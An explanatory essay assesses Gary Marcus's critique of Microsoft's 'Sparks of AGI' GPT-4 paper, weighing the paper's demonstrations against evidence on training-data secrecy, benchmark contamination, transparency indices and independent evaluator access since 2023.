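# Gary Marcus's "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?": the critique and the evidence for and against it

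## What Marcus's post said

"The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?" is a short essay that Gary Marcus published on his Substack newsletter in March 2023. In it, he attacks Microsoft researchers' claim that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Nobody has agreed on a more exact definition, and this causes much of the dispute.

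Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. He first studied how children learn grammatical rules and later founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. He has long argued that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, will not reach general intelligence on their own.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. A language model like GPT-4 learns from an enormous body of text, its training data, to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces answers by making such predictions repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave impressive scores, including a simulated bar exam result around the top 10% of test takers. In the report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its hardware, the computing power behind it or how the company had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. GPT-4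 was therefore a closed model, which outsiders could question through OpenAI's service but could not inspect.

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that the partnership gave Microsoft's researchers early access to GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues tried an earlier version of the model on a wide range of tasks and reported the results in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4" (the Sparks paper). Marcus replied the next day. The website of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, reprinted his essay with the subtitle "Marching into the future with an obstructed view."

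Marcus had made half of the argument before the Sparks paper came out. In a post on GPT-4's release, reprinted in Communications of the ACM, he called the model both amazing and a failure, and its launch "a step backwards for science". He complained that OpenAI had passed off a product announcement as research, so that nobody outside the company could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. He treated Microsoft's paper as a second example.

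Marcus declines to give his "usual critical blow-by-blow" in this post. *My Bet*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the usual routine with some impatience: a new model appears, Marcus shows it failing at trivial tasks, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critics move on to harder ones. Here he spends one sentence on such failures, listing hallucination (fluent false statements), reliability and planning as unsolved, before turning to what he calls a deeper issue. Most of his argument concerns what outsiders can know about a model and who gets to know it, so showing that a later model hallucinates less does not rebut the post.

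### The label

Marcus first objects to the wording. The Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system, which he finds silly because it is "entirely open to interpretation". He asks whether a calculator would also count as an early, incomplete AGI, or Siri, or Eliza, the 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions.

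A calculator does arithmetic, as a general intelligence would. If "incomplete version" means only "has some of the abilities", a calculator qualifies and the phrase rules out nothing. The objection works only if the researchers offered no threshold that GPT-4 meets and a calculator doesn't. That seems true of the phrase, but less true of what Marcus himself identifies as the paper's core claim, that GPT-4 shows "a form of general intelligence" through abilities such as reasoning, creativity and deduction. A calculator lacks that breadth. The phrase still doesn't specify how much breadth is needed, or at what level, so his complaint still applies there.

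One reader argued in a comment under the post that AGI means the level of an ordinary person, mistakes included, and that GPT-4 fell somewhere in that range for most conversation. The same reader thought Marcus was entirely right about secrecy. It is reasonable to hold both views, since the post contains several arguments that a person can accept or reject separately.

### Testing and the training data

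Marcus next argues that the core claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny", because scientists have no access to the training data. A model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without working it out. Researchers call training data contaminated if it includes test questions or close variants of them, and Marcus mentions existing reports of contamination in GPT-4. Evidence of intelligence would have to come from generalization, meaning success on cases unlike those in the training data, and nobody can be sure which cases qualify without knowing what the data contained.

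This argument rests on two premises. The first is that the Sparks demonstrations count for little unless the tasks were new to the model, which is fair for most of them. The second, that only the training data can establish that a task is new, is too strong. An examiner can invent a problem or use an event from after the training cutoff, the date after which little or no material entered the data. Marcus seems to accept this himself. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said he would be "genuinely impressed" by an AI that could follow the ironies and surprises of new films absent from its training data. Anyone who has seen a new film could try a test like that on a closed model without access to its training data.

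A narrower but still serious criticism remains, because outsiders could not check whether the particular examples in the Sparks paper were new to GPT-4. Inventing a problem does not guarantee that it is new, since the web may already contain a very similar one that the inventor has never seen.

The complaint about the label doesn't depend on any of this, and the question about the calculator would remain even if OpenAI had published all of its training data. Outsiders might also learn a lot about GPT-4's reasoning by testing it on new problems and still have no agreed way to decide whether that reasoning amounts to an "early" AGI. In that case, Marcus would be right about the vagueness but wrong that testing was impossible. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, took roughly this position in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023),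 saying that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims."

The words "unfalsifiable" and "reproducible" don't appear in Marcus's post, though summaries often say he called the claim unfalsifiable or the results not reproducible. An unfalsifiable claim is one that no possible observation could refute, which comes close to his point about the label. His point about the training data is different because it concerns access, which OpenAI could have provided. A result is reproducible if others can obtain it again with the same method and model. "Sparks" used a version of GPT-4 that was never released to the public, so Marcus could have argued that its results weren't reproducible, but he didn't. The closest he comes is the phrase "unreviewed and unreviewable", near the end, about the companies' claims in general.

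Marcus also says in the post that he doesn't think GPT-4 has much to do with AGI. But if nobody can test whether GPT-4 has a form of general intelligence, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that it lacks one. His position is partly defensible because contamination inflates successes and rarely explains failures, so an outsider can trust an observed failure more than an observed success. Still, failures show only that a model is unreliable and leave open whether it is general.

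Marcus then makes a charge that, if true, would rule out fresh questions as a way around the problem. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and his co-author on *Rebooting AI*, had told him that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training corpus. Marcus says this kills the scientific community's ability to test whether the models generalize to new cases, which he considers the most critical question. He gives no source beyond the conversation. OpenAI did confirm that it collected users' prompts, since it had people compare GPT-4's answers with its predecessor's on 5,214 of them, but that was an evaluation and does not show that OpenAI trained on the prompts.

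If Davis was right, a question typed into the service may end up in the next model's training data, which would make it unsuitable for reuse and make comparisons between successive models unreliable. But the question is no less new the first time someone asks it. Marcus's stronger conclusion would require the model to absorb questions as fast as people can write them.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that Marcus had used to expose failures in GPT-3. One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on those questions, and suggested rewording them before declaring them solved. Someone reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is weak evidence, since so few were tried and a reworded question may still closely resemble one in the training data. Still, the episode fits the moderate version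 of Marcus's charge, that published questions lose their value, better than the stronger version, that testing no longer works.

### Secrecy and scientific credit

In the post's two best-known passages, Marcus compares Microsoft and OpenAI to a crank and to Coca-Cola. He asks readers to imagine that "some random crank" wants scientific credit for a great idea but refuses to explain how it works and offers only to show them its output. They would, he says, archive the message without reading on. He accepts that Coca-Cola is free to keep its formula secret, but argues that nobody owes the company scientific credibility for advances they know nothing about. In his view, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted both secrecy and scientific credibility. They kept trade secrets but published with abstracts, graphs and tables, as if other scientists had vetted the work.

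This is an argument about the norms of science, and it would hold even if GPT-4 were an AGI. Its main premise is that credit depends on disclosing enough for others to check. The comparison with the crank is somewhat unfair, because the crank picks which outputs you see, while the public could put its own questions to GPT-4, or at least to the released version. Marcus also exaggerates when he says that the companies had revealed "absolutely nothing" about the model, including its architecture and training set. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that it was later tuned using human ratings. OpenAI had also published its own checks for contamination. The exaggeration does little to weaken his argument, because these disclosures would not let an outsider rebuild the model or search its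 training data.

Marcus then changes the drinks example to imagine Coca-Cola releasing a self-improving formula that might end democracy, give people fatal medical advice or talk them into crimes. The public, he suggests, would want hearings. He argues that by shutting scientists out, Microsoft and OpenAI had left only themselves able to address risks that fall on everyone. "We must demand transparency", he concludes, and failing that "we must contemplate shutting these projects down."

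This step requires more assumptions than the others: that the systems are dangerous, that outsiders could reduce the danger if they saw more, and that disclosure would not add to it. OpenAI disputed the last assumption when it gave safety as a reason for withholding details. It also said that it planned to share further technical details with selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. Such confidential inspection might have addressed Marcus's worry about the two companies acting alone, but it would have done little for his worry about science, which requires that any competent rival be able to check the work.

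### Doubting GPT-4 and fearing it

Days later Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To many people this looked like a reversal. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written the day before the letter became public, Marcus insisted that his beliefs had not changed and that language models were still an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. In the near term he was worried about "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software that is widely deployed and increasingly connected to other software and to people. He wrote that the critical variable is power, which often comes down to access, so a person of modest intelligence who holds the nuclear codes can do more harm than a genius who doesn't.

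Marcus signed the letter even though it cited the Sparks paper, which he had just described as a press release "masquerading as science". The letter states that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and its footnote for that claim cites the paper alongside the GPT-4 Technical Report. Marcus wrote afterwards that the letter was "too hypey" about the imminence of AGI and that he had held his nose. He would have preferred a proposal he had drafted a month earlier with the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner. It called for a temporary ban on wide deployment, but not on research, and a phased release modeled on the approval of medicines. He also remarked that nobody could apply the letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", without knowing how large GPT-4 was, and the secrecy he had complained about kept that information from the public.

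The sharpest objection came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* he asked how signatories who had ridiculed GPT could now call it dangerous. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he argued, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and the labs should hurry. Marcus's position is not inconsistent in this way, because he thinks harm depends on how widely people rely on a flawed system, and trust in a somewhat better system may grow faster than its reliability. The objection is stronger against the letter itself, which asked for a halt to training, whereas Marcus's reasons support limits on deployment. Marcus came close to conceding this when he said he would have preferred a different moratorium. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* he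 explained that by endorsing the letter he had meant that the field should slow down and work on making AI trustworthy and reliable. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that he did not sign the one-line statement about the risk of extinction that business leaders and specialists issued that spring.

Marcus did not soften his opinion of the Sparks paper. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which Fortune excerpted as *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, he calls it a paper, "not peer-reviewed, that grandiosely claimed" to have found sparks of AGI. He presents it as an example of a common industry trick, passing off half-finished AI as AGI "when nobody is particularly close". This is harsher than his 2023 post and in one respect less careful. In the post he said that outsiders could not test the claim, but in the book he treats it as plainly false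 without returning to the training data. He also gives the definition of AGI that he had found missing from Microsoft's phrase: AI "at least as powerful and flexible as human intelligence". By that standard GPT-4 was not AGI, but the Microsoft researchers had called it incomplete, and the definition does not settle what an incomplete AGI would look like. Marcus has since continued to reject announcements of AGI, most recently with two co-authors in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

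## The Microsoft evidence: demonstrations by researchers with early access

Marcus wrote almost nothing about the experiments in the 155-page Sparks paper. Bubeck, who then led the machine learning foundations group at Microsoft Research, spent several months with his colleagues giving GPT-4 tasks and recording what it produced. They worked from a 1994 definition of intelligence that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They picked tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields to fit those abilities. They therefore had more of a standard than Marcus's question about the calculator suggests, although the definition doesn't set a level of ability that a system must reach.

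### Three of the tasks

The best-known task was drawing a unicorn. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the month the paper came out, Bubeck recalled that GPT-4's early answers impressed him but that he didn't trust them, since any of them might have been on the internet already. One night he thought of his three-year-old daughter, who loves unicorns, and asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents with typed commands. The program it wrote drew an imperfect, rather abstract animal with a horn, a tail and legs. Bubeck was sure there was no TikZ unicorn online ("who would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language?") and concluded that the model really understood what a unicorn is.

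He hadn't seen the training data, so this was a guess, and a single counterexample in a forum post would make it wrong. Bubeck said that further experiments had confirmed it. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, describes a follow-up in which the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again, which it did. This is better evidence than the first drawing. The version they tested handled only text, so unless it had memorized the whole program, it had to find the head in the code and put a horn in the right place.

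The researchers also asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows with gaps between them, then resting the laptop on the eggs with its screen facing down and its keyboard facing up (in other words, closed), so that its flat surface would support the next layer. Probably nobody had published that exact puzzle before, and spreading the load over nine eggs is a sensible idea. It is less clear whether the answer required any grasp of weight and balance, since there is plenty of written advice about putting flat, rigid things under other things.

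One of the team's first requests was for a proof, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In the standard proof, you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one. The result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. Euclid gave a version of this more than two thousand years ago and many textbooks repeat it, so it was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, and the model only had to put it into verse. Doing so is less impressive than it looks, because these models rhyme easily. One blogger who went through the paper section by section suggested that a poem that *doesn't* rhyme would have been a harder request.

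Many of the other examples also combine familiar subjects and forms in ways that probably nobody had tried before. The researchers had GPT-4 write a letter to Mahatma Gandhi's wife in his voice, supporting an electron's campaign for US president. The training data surely contained a lot about Gandhi, electrons and campaign letters, but not that letter. Whether this counts as generalization depends on how different a case must be from the training data, and Marcus doesn't settle that in his post.

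The paper also includes a case in which familiarity seems to have misled GPT-4. The researchers gave it reversed versions of some common functions for handling text, and it used them as if they were the ordinary versions.

### Bubeck's case for asking new questions

Bubeck accepted the premise of Marcus's argument about training data. He said on the podcast that his team didn't know exactly what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so Microsoft's early access evidently did not include the data. He said the model "might have seen everything", and he thought this made benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, meaningless for GPT-4. His example was BIG-bench, a large suite of tests from Google. Its creators had put a distinctive code in the files to check whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that it had seen all of BIG-bench. Reproducing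 the code shows only that some text containing it was in the training data, but that is enough to make any GPT-4 score on the benchmark suspect.

He also complained that benchmarks had become too easy for GPT-4. These two complaints are hard to combine, because a model trained on a test's answers will do well however hard the test is. His point about exams written for people is better. GPT-4 had passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the website that hosted it. But GPT-4 would not remember today's work tomorrow, and a job interview doesn't test for that because employers can assume that people will.

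Bubeck's alternative was to ask difficult, creative questions whose answers a search engine would not find, and then to keep the conversation going. He wanted to see whether the model could explain its answer, or use a software tool that the questioner had just made up. He considered this kind of interaction "of the essence of intelligence". This is a serious reply to Marcus's claim that testing was impossible, because each follow-up question depends on the previous answer, so the training data is less likely to contain the whole exchange. Its weakness is that the questioner still has to judge what is new, as Bubeck did with the unicorn.

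One test in the paper deals with novelty more systematically. The researchers had used LeetCode, a website where programmers practice interview questions, for the mock interviews. To get fresh questions, they collected 100 LeetCode problems posted after October 8, 2022, when GPT-4's main training had already ended. They reported that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on these problems. Unlike with the unicorn, readers know how many problems there were and how the researchers chose them.

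But a problem can be much older than its LeetCode posting. The site collects questions that companies already ask, and a good way to get one added is to report on its discussion board that a big technology company used it in an interview. So some of the 100 problems may have been online almost word for word before the cutoff. Nobody could find out how many without searching the training data, which makes Marcus's complaint a serious objection to the most careful test described here.

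Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 had trouble with planning, which he blamed on the way it generates text, one word after another. In his favorite example, the researchers gave it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and asked which single digit to change so that the result would change in a specified way. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random, where a person would try several before answering. It then made more mistakes in justifying that choice, because the wrong answer had become part of the text it was continuing.

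The paper's arithmetic results suggest a narrower weakness, which is that GPT-4 was much worse at steps it didn't write down. When the researchers told it to write out every intermediate step in problems like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, its accuracy rose to 100% with numbers up to 40 and 90% with numbers up to 200.

GPT-4 also had no memory between sessions. It could use an invented tool after reading a description, but it needed the same description again the next day. Bubeck called it a "lowercase" AGI for this reason. He thought it would deserve the capital letters if it had memory and could learn, though he acknowledged that not everyone would consider those two additions enough. This partly explains what "incomplete" meant. He also said that GPT-4 still hallucinated a lot. When asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave the wrong gate. He didn't know whether anyone would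 ever fix this problem in language models.

Marcus and Bubeck disagreed about how much GPT-4's successes counted for, but hardly about its failures. Marcus had listed hallucination, reliability and planning as unsolved, and Bubeck himself named a test that GPT-4 clearly failed, proving theorems that no human could prove.

### What a demonstration can establish

A demonstration shows that a behavior occurs. The restored horn, for example, shows that a language model can repair a drawing by editing its code. But a claim of general intelligence is about how widely and reliably a system succeeds, and to judge that, readers need to know how often it fails.

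Bubeck's team explored for months and chose their examples from what they found, so the examples are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds at a kind of task one time in ten, someone who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A reader who is shown only that success can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. The team printed a fair number of failures, and there is no sign that they hid others. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, told the New York Times that the behaviors "are not always consistent".

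Even a single success can be hard to judge. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" presents one of GPT-4's mathematical proofs as correct, but an online reader objected that a crucial step made no sense. Given a function *g* and two numbers *x* and *y*, with *g*(*x*) greater than *x*² and *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) no greater than 2*xy*, GPT-4 concluded without explanation that *g*(*y*) must be less than *y*². Other readers supplied the missing reason. If *g*(*y*) were at least *y*², then *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) would be greater than *x*² + *y*², which is at least 2*xy* because (*x* − *y*)² cannot be negative. The first reader then changed the objection from "incorrect" to "incomplete". The step was true, but nobody could tell from the printed proof whether GPT-4 had left out an obvious reason or had only imitated the look of a proof there.

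Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that fluent text showed anything like human reasoning or common sense. She told the Times that everybody anthropomorphizes complicated machines, including people who work in the field, and that constantly comparing AI with humans, "like some sort of game show competition", was the wrong way to think about these systems. Anthropomorphizing is a problem for Bubeck's method, because the person having the conversation also decides whether the model understood. In a podcast, Bubeck himself called it "a big danger", but he also described taking GPT-4's advice after an argument with his wife, and said that he could not distinguish its grasp of other people's thoughts from an adult's. It is less of a problem for the LeetCode result, because the site's checks determine whether a program passes. If Gopnik is right that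 humans are the wrong comparison, we can learn as little from GPT-4's childish mistakes in arithmetic as from its exam scores.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", which is close to what Marcus had written. Sap noted that the authors admit in their introduction that their approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. They deserve credit for saying so, but the title made a much bolder impression. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, told the Times that they had been unsure how to describe the system's behavior and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This is all good reason to want the results of every attempt, not only those in the paper, though it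 doesn't mean that GPT-4 failed to draw the unicorn.

The blogger who went through the paper was friendlier to the authors but not much more convinced. The blogger thought they had set out to make a case, which is fine as long as they also report the limitations, but found some of the tests too leading. If the prompt mentions that GPT-4 can call a search engine or a calculator, a call to one becomes a likely continuation of the text, so it would be stronger evidence if the model used a tool without such a hint. The blogger learned little new from the paper, still didn't think GPT-4 was close to AGI, and thought the answer depended on how one defines AGI.

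### The unreleased version

Other researchers could not repeat the demonstrations and count the failures themselves, because Microsoft's team had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet tuned to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. The Times concluded that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims. Microsoft said the public system was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested.

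Readers could not check the paper's result by giving the public GPT-4 the puzzle about the eggs. The tuning might have caused a bad answer, and a good answer would not show how often the earlier version had succeeded. This objection damages the paper more than the one about training data, because it applies even to tasks that were certainly new.

Bubeck had his own doubts about studying large models by looking at what they do. He compared it to staring at a waterfall in the hope of understanding how water freezes. He said the field needed small, controlled experiments, and he described one his group had run. The researchers trained one neural network on systems of linear equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both could solve systems with three variables, the kind they had trained on, but only the second could handle four or five. That counts as generalization because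 the researchers knew the training equations had only three variables, whereas they didn't know what related examples GPT-4 had trained on for any of the tasks they gave it.

Two years later Bubeck, by then working at OpenAI, debated the linguist Emily Bender on whether language models understand anything. Bender had helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot" for programs that string words together without understanding them. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the event's host, the Computer History Museum, she argued that a claim of understanding is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence and cannot rest on hidden data. She said that putting text in and getting text out tests only how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck replied that benchmarks don't show understanding either, and that one can judge understanding only by interacting with a system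 and probing how deep it goes.

Both positions have a weakness. If a model's answers can never show anything beyond its fit to the training data, it's unclear what Bender would look for if OpenAI gave her the data. Outsiders may need the data to know which answers are impressive, and that more modest version of her view is much easier to defend. Bubeck also said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". If so, two people can test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and have no way to settle the disagreement, which is roughly what has happened since 2023.

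### Access since 2023

Companies have not become much more open since 2023 about what goes into their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score the major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI ranked second in 2023 and is now in the bottom two with Meta.

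The fall is partly due to stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed its questions and set stricter standards for several of them. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but had stopped doing so by the 2025 index.

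Training data remains among the subjects companies are most secretive about, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Marcus said scientists needed this information to tell generalization from memory. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, doesn't reveal the overlap. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but still scored only 32 and 26.

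Some companies now let chosen outsiders see internal records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it has begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would do something similar with selected third parties.

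The first big test of the arrangement concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. That is a different question from whether a model is generally intelligent, but checking the answer poses the same problem. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff spent August 12 to October 29 studying test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewing researchers. They neither requested nor received permission to use the unreleased models themselves. Bubeck's team, by contrast, could use a model freely but knew nothing about its training data.

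The access revealed information that the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it said it was plausible that AI was more than doubling that speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

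Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. This is a clear improvement on the Sparks paper, whose authors worked for a major investor in OpenAI and did not know what the training data contained. But it falls short of what Marcus asked for, because other scientists can't examine the redacted evidence and dispute METR's interpretation of it.

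Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee on December 4, 2026, declining to hand over the unredacted report. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (2026). He argued that reasons for not publishing the material don't justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

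## What outsiders could test without the training data

In April 2023, Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, backed Marcus's claim that nobody could seriously test GPT-4 from outside. In *closed ai models make bad baselines*, a post written with help from nine colleagues, including Maarten Sap, she argued that researchers cannot meaningfully study closed models at all, and quoted Marcus's line about Coca-Cola with approval. She was writing mainly for junior researchers who felt they had to compare their own models with GPT-4 to get published.

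When a researcher shows that a closed model can do something, the result may only reflect what was in the training data. Rogers gives the example of ChatGPT playing chess, badly, which is less surprising for a language model given how many records of chess games are online. If the researcher finds something the model can't do, the developer can train the next version on the failed questions, so the finding soon goes out of date and the next researcher has fewer errors to find.

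Rogers's argument is strong against using GPT-4 as a baseline for other models, but weaker against studying it at all. If a model fails a test, the developer's later changes to it don't alter that result. Rogers also accepts that GPT-4 is an "existence proof" that some unknown mixture of current methods and data can reach its level of performance.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain this exception in more detail in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They conclude that a closed model is good enough for showing that something is possible, or for producing solutions that people can check. They think it can support a reliable evaluation only in principle, because the company may change the model between tests. The service may also add hidden instructions, filters or a web search, and a tester can't tell which part produced the answer.

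In *Mind your Language (Model)* (August 2023), Luccioni and Rogers applied the argument to the Sparks paper. Bubeck's team had tried to invent tasks that weren't on the internet. Luccioni and Rogers replied that OpenAI had very likely also trained GPT-4 on its own data, including material users had sent it, so even a perfect search of the web would not prove that a task was new.

They add that nobody has a good method for comparing test questions with training data beyond looking for near-exact matches, which is a problem for open models too. If so, publishing GPT-4's training data might have shown that its unicorn drawing was copied, but would not have fully answered Marcus's question.

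### Problems from before and after the cutoff

By the time Rogers wrote, outsiders had found a way to test GPT-4 for memorization. Horace He, a software engineer, gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. If it had been equally good at both groups, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been 1 in 184,756. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, though the recent problems might have been harder.

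Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reported He's result in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, also found evidence against that explanation. They tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. OpenAI had given September 2021 as the training cutoff, and Codeforces is unlikely to have made its easy problems much harder that same week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

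OpenAI's own Codeforces score was not inflated in this way, because the company had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very poorly on them. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about the exams. To check for contamination, OpenAI had taken three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. This would miss a question reposted with different names and numbers. OpenAI had all the data Marcus wanted to see, but this method couldn't rule out contamination.

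These results look very different from Microsoft's finding that GPT-4 did as well as people on LeetCode problems posted after its main training. Difficulty may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Codeforces problems, unlike many of LeetCode's, are new when posted.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, repeated the comparison with thousands of Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They had GPT-4 write a program for each problem and counted how many test cases (inputs with known correct outputs) the program passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If GPT-4 was remembering solutions, it should have done better on problems that appeared there more often, but only among those from before the cutoff.

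Roberts and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio. If the probability of passing a test case is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count increases by one, and a ratio of 1 means no relationship. Allowing for difficulty, they found a ratio of 1.045 (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051) for the 6,738 problems from before the cutoff, which means the odds rose 4.5% per unit. For the 1,378 later problems, the ratio was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014). The two intervals don't overlap.

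This is good evidence that GPT-4 had learned from copies of the older problems, but the effect is modest. With natural logarithms, a problem that appears 1,000 times as often is about 6.9 units higher on the log scale, which multiplies the odds of passing by about 1.36 and raises a 50% chance to about 58%. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how much of GPT-4's success came from memory, since one copy of a solution might have been enough for GPT-4 to memorize it.

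Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden factors, so something other than memory might explain the pattern. It probably isn't that widely copied problems are more standard and therefore easier, because GPT-4 should then have kept its advantage on them after the cutoff. A harder objection to dismiss is that programmers had had less time to copy the newer problems, which may make the GitHub count a worse measure of how well known they were. The problems also changed over time, with the typical input in the printed test cases growing from 18 characters to 38. And GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems, which is a little odd if it had memorized them.

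They also used Project Euler, a website of difficult mathematical puzzles. GPT-4 solved none of the 72 puzzles from after the cutoff. The researchers had asked it for only the answer, while people usually write a program to find it, so this was a very hard test for a model that hadn't seen the answer. For puzzles from before the cutoff, the odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.478, much higher than on Codeforces. They couldn't estimate a ratio for the later puzzles because GPT-4 solved none of them.

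GPT-4 still passed some test cases for the later Codeforces problems, and more on easy problems than on hard ones. Roberts and colleagues took this as a sign that it was doing more than remembering. Marcus was therefore wrong that outsiders couldn't run serious tests, although their tests largely confirmed his suspicions about contamination.

The method relies on a date that OpenAI chose to disclose. A sudden drop in performance like the one in September 2021 can reveal a cutoff even if the developer keeps it secret, and Roberts and colleagues suggest using their method to check developers' stated dates. But if a model does equally well on old and new problems, a tester who doesn't know the cutoff can't tell whether the model generalizes or was trained on all of them.

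*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, found no stated training-data cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Anthropic states a cutoff of June 2026 for its current models, which leaves only a few months of later problems to test them on. A single cutoff date can also be misleading. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has main training data that ends in September 2025, but the data for its later training runs to May 2026.

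More recent comparisons have found smaller gaps that are harder to interpret. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three models all scored higher on olympiad problems from before their cutoffs, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs, by 3.99% at most. Some of that decline may not be due to contamination, because a new case can require medical knowledge that didn't exist when the model was trained.

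A tester can try to correct for changes in the problems by using control models whose training cutoffs come later than all the problems. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives an example where this failed. The controls improved more on the later programming problems than GPT-5 did. The correction assumes that all the models would follow the same trend without contamination, and here they evidently didn't.

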